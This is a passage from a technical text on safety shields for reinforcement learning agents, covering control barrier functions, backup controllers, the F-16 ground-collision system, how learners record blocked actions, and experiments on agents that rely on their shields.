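Projection moves all the unsafe proposals to the boundary of the safe set, so in 60% of cases the car now passes the lorry as closely as the shield allows. Krasowski and colleagues observed that an action on the boundary often leaves few safe actions afterwards, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row can shrink the safe set to almost nothing. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the boundary. They also cite Fisac and colleagues, who argue that replacing an unsafe action with the one that leads furthest away from danger performs better than projection in uncertain real environments.

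Replacing a blocked action with a random safe one raises the probability of every safe action by the same amount. This encourages exploration, but it makes it harder for the agent to use what it has learned, because every unsafe proposal leads to a random safe action. A failsafe controller concentrates the experience on the action it selects. Masking preserves the policy's relative probabilities for the safe actions, so it distorts exploration least.

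Random replacement did best on average in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, so the replacement that distorts least doesn't guarantee the best learning. They also report an energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which a failsafe controller beat random replacement. A compromise by Shao and colleagues draws several random actions near the proposed one and executes the closest safe one. If none is safe, it uses a failsafe action.

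A fully trained policy no longer explores, which makes the nearest safe action a more attractive replacement, especially when the shield has to intervene often. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a simulated robot that had to find its way past obstacles without a map, using *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with light. When the shield could read the lidar but the policy could not, the robot reached its target in 47% of runs if the shield returned any safe action, and in 69% if it returned the safe action whose turn was closest to the turn the policy proposed. For two fully trained policies with working lidar, the same change raised success from 90% to 92% for one and made no difference for the other.

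### Control barrier functions

Projection was easy in the steering example because the safe actions formed an interval. For a robot with several motors, the shield needs a fast way to test which commands are safe. A *control barrier function* is a function h of the system's state x that is zero or positive where the state is safe and negative elsewhere. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, apply it to systems whose motion depends on the command u in the following way:

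```
Motion:            dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) · u
Safety condition:  ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x) · u)  ≥  −α(h(x))
```

The left side of the safety condition is the rate at which h changes under the command u. Because α is increasing and α(0) = 0, the condition allows h to fall quickly when the system is far from the boundary, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the boundary. Some older versions of the condition did not allow h to fall anywhere, which would stop a drone from ever flying towards a wall.

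The shield then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

```
minimise    ½ · ‖u − u_proposed‖²
subject to  the safety condition
```

This is projection with a particular test for safety. The problem is called a *quadratic program* because it minimises a squared distance under conditions that are linear in u. With one condition and no limits on the command, a formula gives the answer directly. The program can also include performance goals. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) proposed this with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

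Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at a commanded speed u and has to stay at least 2 metres away. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 2, and let α(h) = 0.5·h. Since h falls at rate u, the safety condition is u ≤ 0.5·h. At 22 metres from the wall, the drone may fly at up to 10 metres per second. At 6 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, so if the controller proposes 5, the shield sends 2. If a gust pushes the drone to 1.8 metres, h is −0.2 and the drone has to back away at 0.1 metres per second or more. Ames and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the condition keeps the system in the safe set and also brings it back if noise or modelling errors push it out.

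A larger α lets the drone approach faster and slow down later, which interferes less but leaves less room for error.

The drone in this example can change its speed instantly. A real drone needs room to brake, so a suitable h would also subtract its braking distance:

h = distance to the wall − 2 − v² / (2b),

where v is its speed towards the wall and b its greatest deceleration. On the boundary of this set, full braking just keeps the drone safe.

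For one drone and one wall, the designer can find h with school physics. In general, finding h is difficult, and Krasowski and colleagues single out environments with moving obstacles. Finding h is now the hard part, as computing the winning region was for the worst-case shield. Once the designer has h, the shield doesn't need a table of states.

### Why a safe action must always exist

All these methods assume that at least one action is safe. A synthesised shield always has a safe action inside the winning region, but handwritten rules for each step don't automatically guarantee one, because individually reasonable rules can together forbid every action.

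*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the term *proper shield* for one that can return an action that satisfies all the rules, whatever the sensors show and has happened before. The rules must therefore be *realizable*, meaning that for every possible input, some output satisfies them. This is a stronger requirement than being *satisfiable*, which only requires that some combination of inputs and outputs satisfies the rules.

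The lidar robot shows how the problem arises. Its first rules only prevented collisions, by blocking turns when an obstacle was too close on that side and limiting forward and backward moves to the free distance. The robot no longer collided, but many runs that would have ended in a crash now timed out as it moved back and forth. The experimenters therefore added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place, which raised the success rate of one fully trained policy from 87% to 90%.

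The new rule can also leave the robot with no permitted move. Suppose it is in a narrow alcove where the collision rules permit only reversing, and it has just reversed from the same spot. The loop rule then forbids reversing too.

How often the shield runs out of safe actions depends on how many past moves the rule keeps in memory and how finely it distinguishes actions. With a memory of 100 moves and a grid of 3 cells for the actions, the shield ran out in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells and the same memory, it never did. A check of the rules before deployment still found situations without a safe action in the 30-cell version, which a designer might have deployed based on the tests alone. Even 500 episodes without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

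The check treats the sensor readings and the shield's memory as an opponent's moves, much as in the water tank game, and tests whether the shield can always choose an allowed output. It can be too strict because it includes situations the shielded robot could never reach. The designer may then have to weaken a rule that would have caused no problems.

The shield also has to find a safe action in time. The robot's shield gives its optimiser a fixed time to find the closest safe action, and if the optimiser fails, a solver returns any safe action. The solver may also take too long, and the paper lists computing time as an open problem.

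### Backup controllers

Even a properly built shield can have no safe action to choose if the real system behaves in a way the model doesn't cover, so the designer still needs a fallback such as braking or landing. In control engineering, the fallback is often the main part of the design.

Engineers in that field call systems that do the job of a shield *run time assurance*. One common design, the *Simplex architecture*, has a complex primary controller, a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches from the primary to the backup when necessary. This is a form of failsafe replacement. Projection with a control barrier function belongs to the other main family, which modifies the command instead of switching controllers.

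Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, see the main attraction of run time assurance as not having to prove the primary controller safe. Safety depends on the monitor and the backup, so the engineer can replace the primary controller without repeating the proof. This is valuable in commercial aviation, where the threshold for "extremely improbable" failures is one in a billion flight hours, which few people would try to demonstrate for a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against relying on run time assurance without any confidence in the primary controller.

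The monitor must switch while the backup can still succeed. It can look up the current state in a safe set computed in advance, or it can simulate the backup manoeuvre as the system runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe a simulation of this kind, which works as follows:

1. Predict where the proposed action would take the system.
2. From there, simulate the backup manoeuvre for a fixed time.
3. Allow the action if the whole predicted path is safe and ends in a *backup set*, a set of states in which the system can remain safely for as long as necessary.
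4. Otherwise, start the backup manoeuvre now.

The last step is safe because the previous check already showed that the backup works from the present state. A safe action is therefore always available if the first state passes the check and the predictions are right. The designer doesn't have to compute a winning region, but the monitor tests each state with only one manoeuvre, so it will sometimes intervene when a different one would still have worked. Predictions also become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

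*Model predictive control* reduces the first of these drawbacks by searching for a plan instead of using a fixed manoeuvre. At each step, an optimiser looks for a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe until it reaches a backup set, with a first action as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds no such sequence at the next step, the system continues with the previous one.

For a car or a hovering drone, the simplest backup set is the states in which the vehicle is at rest. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area for fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in flight, and a safe orbit for spacecraft.

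Stopping can be dangerous for cars and drones as well. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that drives on, and a hovering drone will eventually run out of battery. A stationary robot is safe only if everything else avoids it. Many designers therefore settle for *passive safety*, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else doesn't count as a violation. This makes a safety proof possible, but the guarantee is weaker than "no collisions".

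The designer also has to decide when the primary controller gets control back. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the state is safe again. A *latched* system waits until a set condition is met, such as reaching a minimum altitude. Returning control early interferes less with the primary controller. But if that controller is still steering toward an unsafe state, the system may switch back and forth, so a latched design seems preferable when the cause of the problem is likely to last.

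### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has flown a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe in a tutorial how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016.

The student was turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity and more than 400 knots when he lost consciousness. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Around the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS detected an imminent crash. It rolled the wings level, pulled up, and completed the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

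Auto GCAS has the essential features of a post-shield. It is separate from the primary controller, here the pilot, and needs no model of how he makes decisions. It overrides his commands only when safety requires it. A warning alone would not have helped a pilot who couldn't hear it. Like the shield that stops the tank's valve from opening at 94 litres, Auto GCAS has to act well before the violation, because a diving aircraft needs height to pull out.

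The main difference is how each system decides when to act. A synthesised shield comes from a game that considers every possible response, so it can wait until the last adequate one is about to become unavailable. Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern, with a prepared recovery manoeuvre. Because it can only level the wings and pull up, it has to intervene while climbing would still clear a ridge, even if the aircraft could avoid the ridge later by turning. However, engineers can analyse and flight-test one manoeuvre far more thoroughly than a strategy with thousands of cases. The ground also doesn't move, so there is no need to assume a hostile opponent, which is what made the second drone so hard to avoid.

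The primary controller is also a pilot rather than a learner in training. Pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so an unnecessary pull-up could spoil a manoeuvre or make the pilot distrust the system. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat avoiding nuisance interventions as a separate design requirement, and they also discuss whether operators should be able to switch such a system off. The Arizona rescue shows that automatic replacement can work in a real emergency, but one case can't show how often the system intervenes needlessly or too late.

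## Choosing what the learner is told about a blocked output

When the learner proposes flying north from cell 4A and the shield lands the drone instead, the learner receives the reward for landing. Nobody observes what reward flying north would have earned. The designer has to decide which action the learner should associate with the reward it received, and whether to penalize the learner for the intervention.

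### Four ways to record a blocked action

A learner updates itself from *learning tuples*, records of the form (state, action, next state, reward). Suppose it proposes the unsafe action a in state s and the shield executes the safe action b, which leads to state s′ and brings the reward r. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step. Here p is the intervention penalty:

| Name | What the learner records |
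|---|---|
| Naive | (s, a, s′, r) |
| Adaption penalty | (s, a, s′, r − p) |
| Safe action | (s, b, s′, r) |
| Both | (s, a, s′, r − p) and (s, b, s′, r) |

The four methods differ only on steps where the shield intervenes. The penalty can be constant, or it can grow with the distance between a and b. An *informed shield*, such as one used in the *Snake* experiments, sends the penalty itself.

One Q-learning step shows the difference. Every table entry starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the penalty is 10. Action b gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, so the update has no next-state term, and each updated entry moves halfway from 0 to the recorded reward.

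| Tuple | Entry for a | Entry for b | Action the learner now prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | 0 | b |
| Adaption penalty | 0.5 × (−1 − 10) = −5.5 | 0 | b |
| Safe action | 0 | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | a |
| Both | −5.5 | −0.5 | b |

With the safe-action tuple, the learner now prefers the unsafe action a, because it has learned a negative value for b and nothing about a. At the next visit it proposes a again, the shield executes b again, and the entry for b falls to −0.75. The entry for a stays at 0 however often this happens, because no record contains a.

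This result depends on the starting values. If the reward for b had been 1 instead of -1, its entry would have risen to 0.5 and the learner would prefer it. A designer using a table could therefore start every entry at a very low value. A neural network doesn't allow this, because its estimate for an action it has never been trained on can be almost anything.

The shield still prevents harm in all four cases, but the mistaken preference can reduce the learner's reward. Suppose another safe action, c, has a reward of −0.2. A learner that values a at 0 keeps proposing a, so the shield keeps executing b, which has a reward of −1. The error also spreads to earlier states. Suppose instead that b is the only safe action in s, and that a move with a reward of −1 leads to s. With γ = 0.9, the move's true value is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. But Q-learning uses the highest value in s, which is the 0 for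 a, and gets −1.

The remedy is to take the maximum over only the safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues describe this for deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network) behind a mask. The learner must know which actions are safe in the next state, so a post-shield that returns only a corrected action doesn't provide enough information.

The naive tuple has a different weakness. If the learner keeps trying both actions, the entries for a and b both approach −1, and the learner ends up indifferent between proposing b and proposing a, which the shield has to replace with b. With a penalty, the entry for a approaches −11 instead.

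It makes sense to log both actions, the reward and the intervention separately, because the designer can then build any of the four tuples later.

### Matching the tuple to the learning algorithm

An on-policy method assumes that its data come from its current policy. In the steering example with a failsafe controller, the policy proposed "straight ahead" with probability 0.2, but the car drove straight ahead in 60% of cases. If the learner records the executed action, an on-policy method will attribute that action to the policy and misestimate how good the policy is. The naive and adaption-penalty tuples avoid this because they record the action the policy proposed.

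Off-policy methods can learn from actions that their policy didn't choose, so the safe-action tuple suits them better. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this tuple only for these methods, and recommend the adaption penalty where possible.

For a mask over a list of actions, the naive and safe-action tuples are identical, because the learner can only propose safe actions. They differ for the mask that squeezes a continuous range. In the steering example, this mask turned a proposal of +6° into +2°. If the learner records +2° as its action and finds that it worked well, it will propose +2° next time, and the mask will turn that into about +0.7°. The learner should record +6°, the proposal that produced the good result.

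Some systems have several parts that learn from the same step but need different records. *Dyna-style* methods, for example, train both a policy and a model that predicts how the environment responds. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy's records contain the proposed action, and the model's contain the executed one. If the model had been trained on proposed actions, it might have learned to predict that steering 24° to the right takes a car safely past a parked lorry, when the shield had limited the angle to 10°.

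*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar division inside the learner. Its off-policy method has an *actor* that proposes actions and a *critic* that estimates their value. The critic learns from the executed action. To estimate the value of the next state, the critic evaluates the action the actor proposes there, after the shield has corrected it. This prevents the kind of error that spread from the untouched entry for a. The penalty for unsafe proposals goes directly to the actor, so it does not distort the critic's estimate of the reward. This seems the cleanest arrangement for a designer who can change the learning algorithm.

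### When learning still converges

A shield changes what the learner's actions do, so a convergence proof for the original task doesn't automatically apply. Alshiekh and colleagues solve this by treating the shield and the environment as a single MDP. With a pre-shield, that MDP is the original one without the unsafe actions. With a post-shield, the unsafe actions remain, but each has the same effect as the action the shield replaces it with.

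Krasowski and colleagues write the second case out. Let ρ(b | s) be the probability that the shield picks b as the replacement in state s. For an unsafe action a, the combined MDP has

```
Transition:  T′(s, a, s′) = Σ ρ(b | s) · T(s, b, s′)     (sum over safe actions b)
Reward:      r′(s, a)     = Σ ρ(b | s) · r(s, b)
```

Nothing changes for safe actions. Suppose the shield replaces an unsafe action a with a random choice between b, which has cost 1, and c, which has cost 3. Proposing a then has an average cost of 2, so the learner sees it as an ordinary but mediocre action. This gives the learner some reason to avoid unsafe proposals even without a penalty, because proposing b is better. If the shield always replaced a with b, the learner would no longer have this reason.

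The combined system is a standard MDP, so any algorithm that converges on standard MDPs also converges here. The replacement probabilities may depend on the state, the shield's memory and the learner's ranked list, but the argument requires that they not change over time, a condition a builder can easily break. If the shield replaces a with b this week and with c next week, proposing a no longer has fixed consequences.

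The regularly updated shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* breaks this condition. After each shield update, the learner's table still contains values it learned under the old shield. At that paper's learning rate of 0.1, an entry must be updated 22 times before the weight of its old value falls below a tenth. If the shield eventually stops changing, the convergence argument applies from then on, with the existing table as the starting point.

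The convergence argument holds exactly for the naive tuple, because each record is an actual step in the combined MDP. It also holds for the adaption penalty, provided that the same proposal in the same state always brings the same expected penalty. It doesn't hold for the safe-action tuple, because the learner never updates the unsafe actions, and Q-learning's convergence requires it to keep updating every action in every state. Restricting the maximum in the Q-learning update to safe actions removes the unsafe ones from the problem.

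A learner can also converge and still propose unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if an unsafe proposal earns the reward of its replacement, the optimal policy may well contain unsafe proposals. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that the optimal policy should not contain them if they are penalized, because the learner could avoid the penalty by proposing the executed action itself. But a real training run may stop well short of an optimal policy.

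### Ranked proposals in a grid world

Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action with its own reward. They consider giving the blocked proposal either a punishment, which corresponds to the "both" tuple, or the same reward as the executed action. In the Q-learning example, the second option would set both entries to −0.5, which none of the four tuples does.

If the learner sends a ranked list of actions, it can update several of them from one step. Suppose it proposes north, west and south, and the shield blocks the first two. The learner then updates north and west as blocked proposals and south as the executed action. If the shield blocks all three and executes east, the learner makes four updates, compared with two when it proposes only one action and the shield replaces it.

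They tested this in a grid of 15 by 9 cells, where a robot had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or another robot that circled the centre. The learner used a Q-table and ε-greedy exploration. Only the agent with three ranked proposals and no penalty found the best path. Shielded agents with a single proposal, or with penalties for blocked proposals, settled on a worse one. None of the shielded agents received the negative rewards that the unshielded agent did.

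Penalties may have made the route worse by reducing exploration, though this is only a guess and the result comes from one small grid. In a Q-table, a penalty lowers the entry for the blocked action and should leave the best safe route unchanged. Without a penalty, however, the learner keeps ranking an unsafe action first, and the shield keeps executing its second or third choice. A penalty soon moves the unsafe action down the ranking, so the lower choices get fewer trials. The shielded agent that reached the maximum reward in their 9×9 grid did receive penalties, and it also sent three ranked proposals.

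### Pendulum and quadrotor experiments

Krasowski and colleagues made a broader comparison on two control tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and keeping a simulated drone that moved only in a vertical plane hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used three off-policy algorithms (TD3, SAC and deep Q-learning) and two versions of the on-policy algorithm PPO, one that chose actions from a list and one that chose them from a continuous range. They trained each configuration ten times, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. All the shields used the same set of safe states, so the comparison was between ways of correcting actions.

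Every shielded agent stayed safe, while the unshielded agents still violated the safety rule after training had converged. Random replacement did better than projection and masking in runs with the naive tuple, where it also needed fewer interventions than projection.

For the drone, averaged over the five algorithms, the tuples compared as follows:

| Tuple | With random replacement | With projection |
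|---|---|---|
| Naive | Good reward | Much lower reward than with replacement |
| Adaption penalty | Highest reward, fewest interventions | Highest reward, fewest interventions |
| Safe action | Worse than naive | Better than naive |
| Both | Worse than naive | Better than naive |

With the adaption penalty, the shielded agents earned more reward than the average unshielded agent, and a constant penalty was enough to achieve this. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the safe-action tuple suits projection better because a projected action is closer to the proposal, so the policy is more likely to have chosen it. A random replacement can be an action that the policy would almost never choose.

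Results varied widely between algorithms, which the averages don't show. In test episodes on the pendulum, the version of PPO that chooses from a list still needed the shield on 28% of steps after training with projection and the safe-action tuple, compared with 3% after training with the naive tuple and practically never with the adaption penalty. TD3 practically never needed the shield, even with the safe-action tuple. These results agree with the argument that on-policy methods should not learn from actions their policy didn't choose.

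Penalties improved learning in this benchmark but coincided with a worse path in the 15×9 grid. This may be partly because the best behaviour lies in different places. A hovering drone earns the most reward well inside the safe set, so a penalty that keeps it away from the edge also helps it do its task. In the grid, a short path can run beside a wall or close to the other robot. The learners also differ. A Q-table stores a separate value for every action, and a ranked list gives it several updates per step. A neural network has to generalise from one proposal to similar ones, so a clear signal that a whole region is bad may help it more. The studies also measured different things, and an agent can earn a good average reward without ever finding the best path.

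For a neural network, I would start with a small constant penalty and compare it with no penalty. Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties may need careful tuning in other environments and could fail altogether. The same applies to giving a bonus for safe behaviour instead.

### How large the penalty should be

Recent work on projection mostly assumes that the learner needs some penalty, and focuses on what form it should take. The penalty is meant to address a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls *action aliasing*, where different proposals lead to the same executed action.

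In the steering example, the shield replaces every proposal above +10° with +10°. A learner that proposes +24° and then +23° or +25° gets the same result, which gives it no information about which direction is better. A constant penalty lowers the value of all these proposals equally. It helps only if the learner sometimes proposes +10° or less and learns from the absence of the penalty.

If the penalty grows with the size of the correction, the learner can immediately tell which direction is safer. A common choice is the squared distance, which gives a penalty of 14² = 196 for +24° and 13² = 169 for +23°, so moving one degree towards the safe range reduces the penalty by 27. *Safety Filtering While Training* also argues for using the size of the correction, because it measures how unsafe the proposal was, whereas a constant penalty treats a slight overshoot and a gross error alike. The designer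 still has to choose a weight that makes the penalty comparable with the ordinary reward.

The designer could also treat the shield as part of the policy and compute how the executed action depends on the proposal. But the executed angle is the same for every proposal between +10° and +30°, so the learner still gets no information about which way to change its proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes adding the distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's training objective. This moves the proposal towards the safe range but has no effect once the proposal reaches the boundary, where the distance is zero. From there, the reward has to guide the policy to the best angle.

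### Training through the shield

Probabilistic logic shields make the executed action depend smoothly on the policy, so the learner can train on the shield's result without a separate penalty in the reward. Yang, Marra and colleagues designed them for *policy gradient* methods such as PPO, which directly adjust the probability of each action (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, 2023).

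In ordinary shielded training, the shield executes actions from a corrected policy π⁺, but the learner adjusts the uncorrected policy π as if π had chosen them. Off-policy learning can handle this mismatch only if every action that π might choose also has some chance of being executed. A shield that blocks actions violates this condition, so the learner may settle on a suboptimal policy even if the shield's safety information is perfect.

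A probabilistic logic shield changes the probabilities before the choice. Let P(safe | s, a) be the probability that action a is safe in state s. Then

```
π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s)
```

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of all actions, weighted by how likely π is to choose them. If every safety probability is 0 or 1, this is the masking formula. Otherwise, the shield makes an action less likely the more dangerous it is, without removing it completely.

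AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023) gives the example of a car at a red light with another vehicle to its right. The car's sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. The safety rules put the probability of a crash at 0.9 if the car accelerates towards an obstacle and 0.4 if it turns towards one. Accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The original policy accelerates with probability 0.5 and has an average safety of 0.592, so the probability of accelerating becomes 0.28 × 0.5 / 0.592 ≈ 0.24. The first three columns below come from this example, and the last follows from the formulas.

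| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Shielded probability | Effect of a higher score on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 | +0.03 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 | +0.01 |

The chance of a safe step rises from 0.592 to about 0.76, but the car still accelerates at the red light about a quarter of the time. A designer who needs a fixed risk limit would have to add a threshold that blocks such actions outright.

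During training, the learner adjusts π to increase the reward of the shielded policy π⁺ and to reduce a *safety loss*, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), weighted by a factor the designer chooses. A policy typically computes a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. For each action, the last column of the table shows how fast log P_π⁺(safe | s) changes when that action's score alone rises. The value for accelerating is negative, so the safety loss lowers that action's score, even if the car braked at that step. The safety loss covers every action at each step, whereas an intervention penalty teaches the learner only about the action it proposed.

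This advantage disappears when the shield is certain that an action is unsafe. The action's shielded probability is then exactly 0, and neither the reward nor the safety loss changes its score. If the policy has an independent score for each action, it gets no signal to stop proposing the unsafe one. Yang and colleagues note that the underlying policy learns to work well with the shield and will probably differ from one trained without it, so removing the shield later would be risky.

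They also claim that their method converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect. They base this on a theorem about ordinary policy gradients, but for neural networks that theorem generally supports convergence only to a local optimum.

### Results for probabilistic logic shields

Yang and colleagues compared their method with unshielded PPO and with PPO behind a shield that rejects unsafe actions. They used three environments, each with two configurations: a grid with stationary fires, a version of Pac-Man, and a racing game in which the car had to stay off the grass. Every agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds.

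With noisy sensors, their method led to 51.3% fewer violations and 4.5% higher reward than unshielded PPO, and 24.5% fewer violations and 6.5% higher reward than the rejecting shield. With perfect sensors, the reductions in violations were similar, but the gains in reward were smaller. Using both the shielded policy gradient and the safety loss led to fewer violations than using either alone.

In the racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected nearby grass but did not account for the car's momentum, so an action that looked safe could still carry it off the track. The probabilistic shield used the same sensors and reduced violations by 50.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the shield allowing some risk, which let the agent learn what the sensors missed.

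In Pac-Man, extending the safety check from one step ahead to three reduced the normalised violation count from 0.82 to 0.57, but increased the time for one evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. With four steps, an evaluation took 27 seconds. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) instead adapted the method to use the probability of staying safe for a limited number of steps if a backup policy takes over after the proposed action.

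*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the compute-intensive calculation by learning the long-term risk from experience. The agent chooses between *options*, such as "drive north to the next junction", each of which may take many steps. An option's safety is the probability that all its steps are safe. For example, three steps with safety probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 1 give 0.855. A critic learns this value by multiplying the safety of the current step by its estimate for the rest of the option, much as Q-learning adds the current reward to an estimate of later rewards. The shield then reweights the options with the same formula as before.

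They tested the method in a simulated city with ten random seeds. In half of the episodes, pedestrians blocked the shortest route to the goal. On the smaller map, the agent also had to repeat its last move with probability 0.3 at every step, so braking late could fail. All methods learned to reach the goal almost optimally on this map. The option shield led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step logic shield if the critic learned during training, and 98% fewer if the critic was trained beforehand. On the larger map, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal, while agents with either version of the option shield did.

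The 75% figure is fairer for an agent that has to learn in the real world, because a critic trained beforehand needs its own data. Part of the improvement may also come from the options themselves, since the one-step agent had to find the whole route one move at a time. A better check is to compare the shielded agent with an unshielded one that used the same options and received penalties through its reward. On the smaller map, the agent with the option shield and a critic that learned during training committed 79% fewer violations than the unshielded agent.

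But that agent had no shield, and the rejecting shield in the earlier experiments sent no penalty. Neither study compared training through the shield with a blocking shield that penalises unsafe proposals, the combination that did best in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. A designer who already has a blocking shield and an adaption penalty therefore has no direct evidence that switching to training through the shield would help. A probabilistic logic shield is most attractive when the safety information is uncertain, as with the car's camera, because it can use a 0.8 probability of an obstacle without rounding it to "obstacle" or "no obstacle".

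## Testing the trained policy with and without the shield

In the *Snake* experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, the simplest learner had one input, the distance to the next apple. It received no information about the other snake, so it could not have learned to avoid that snake. With a shield in training and testing, it still won 96 of 100 test games, while an agent that trained and played without a shield won 54. The difference shows that the learner and its shield do well together, but not that the learner learned anything about safety.

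Behind a correct worst-case shield, a policy that picks actions at random has the same accident record as a perfect one. To find out whether the policy itself is safe, an engineer has to look at what it does without the shield, and there are several reasons to expect trouble:

- The learner may overrate unsafe actions that the shield always replaced.
- It has little or no experience of states close to harm, because the shield kept it away from them.
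- The best behaviour with a shield may be dangerous without one. If the shield always turns the drone away in time, the drone loses little by flying straight at a building.

A policy *relies on the shield* if removing the shield makes the policy less safe. This does no harm while the shield works, but it matters if the designer wants to remove the shield, if the shield can fail or respond late, or if somebody reuses the policy in another system.

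### The Snake experiment

Könighofer and colleagues asked whether feedback from the shield keeps the agent from relying on it. Their *informed shield* gives a negative reward for every action it would block in the current state, including actions the agent did not propose.

Deep Q-learning agents trained for 270,000 steps in four setups: one without a shield, one with an ordinary shield, and two with informed shields. The ordinary shield and the strict informed shield blocked any turn with a collision risk above 0.01, while the permissive informed shield blocked only turns with a risk above 0.5. The agent received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action, the same as for losing a game.

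The experiment had two reward schemes. A "conservative" agent earned 30 for each apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, but nothing for cutting off its opponent. A "reckless" agent earned 10 for each apple and 100 for any win, which encouraged it to get close to the other snake and make it crash.

During training, every shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded one. Among the conservative agents, those with the strict threshold did slightly worse than the one with the permissive threshold, because the strict shield kept the snake away from apples in slightly risky places, and the opponent sometimes finished first. Könighofer and colleagues plotted these results against training steps rather than games. Shielded games last longer early in training, so comparing agents after the same number of games would have given the shielded ones more experience.

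Every 10,000 steps, the experimenters paused training and had each policy play 1,000 games without a shield. Under both reward schemes, agents trained without a shield had fewer collisions in these games than those trained with one, the reverse of the order when the shield was on. For the conservative agent, training with the strict informed shield led to considerably fewer collisions than training with the ordinary shield, while the permissive informed shield made no visible difference.

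The finished reckless agents then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield without feedback | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four policies look equally good. They won between 906 and 925 games, a difference that could be due to chance, and lost the rest because the opponent ate its apples first. With the shield off, the gap between the best and worst policies is 172 games, which testing only with the shield on would not have shown.

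Feedback helped, since both agents that received it won more unshielded games than the shielded agent that did not. But neither won nearly as many as the agent trained without a shield, which had crashed often during training. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

They suggest that the danger might be harder to learn when the punished action is further from the accident. An unshielded snake is punished when it crashes, but an informed shield punishes the turn that could lead to a crash several moves later.

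The experiment didn't test this explanation, because it varied only the risk threshold. A test would vary the distance, for example by shortening the shield's horizon. The threshold results don't favour the explanation either. A turn with a collision risk above 0.5 is presumably closer to a crash than one with a risk of 0.02, so if the explanation were right, the permissive shield's penalties should have been easier to learn from. But its agent won fewer unshielded games than the strict shield's agent, though it also received fewer penalties.

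Two other explanations fit at least as well. The shielded snakes may have had too little practice near collisions. They may also have learned a style of play that only works with protection, since all three shielded reckless agents concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples. This second explanation fits the conservative agent less well, because that agent got no reward for cutting off its opponent.

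The study reports only one trained policy for each condition, so luck in training could explain part of the 94-win gap between the unshielded agent and the best informed one, although the same pattern appeared under both reward schemes. Each policy played 1,000 games, which is too many for luck in the games to explain a gap that large.

### Withdrawing the shield during training

In 2023, Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, reported that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". They used six grid tasks in which the agent can't see the whole situation:

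- **Obstacle:** find the exit of a maze with traps, without knowing the starting position or exactly how far each move goes.
- **Refuel:** drive a rover to the opposite corner without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy.
- **Evade:** reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent.
- **Avoid:** cross a grid while keeping away from patrolling robots.
- **Intercept:** catch a robot before it leaves through one of two exits.
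- **Rocks:** collect a valuable rock and deliver it, but leave dangerous rocks alone.

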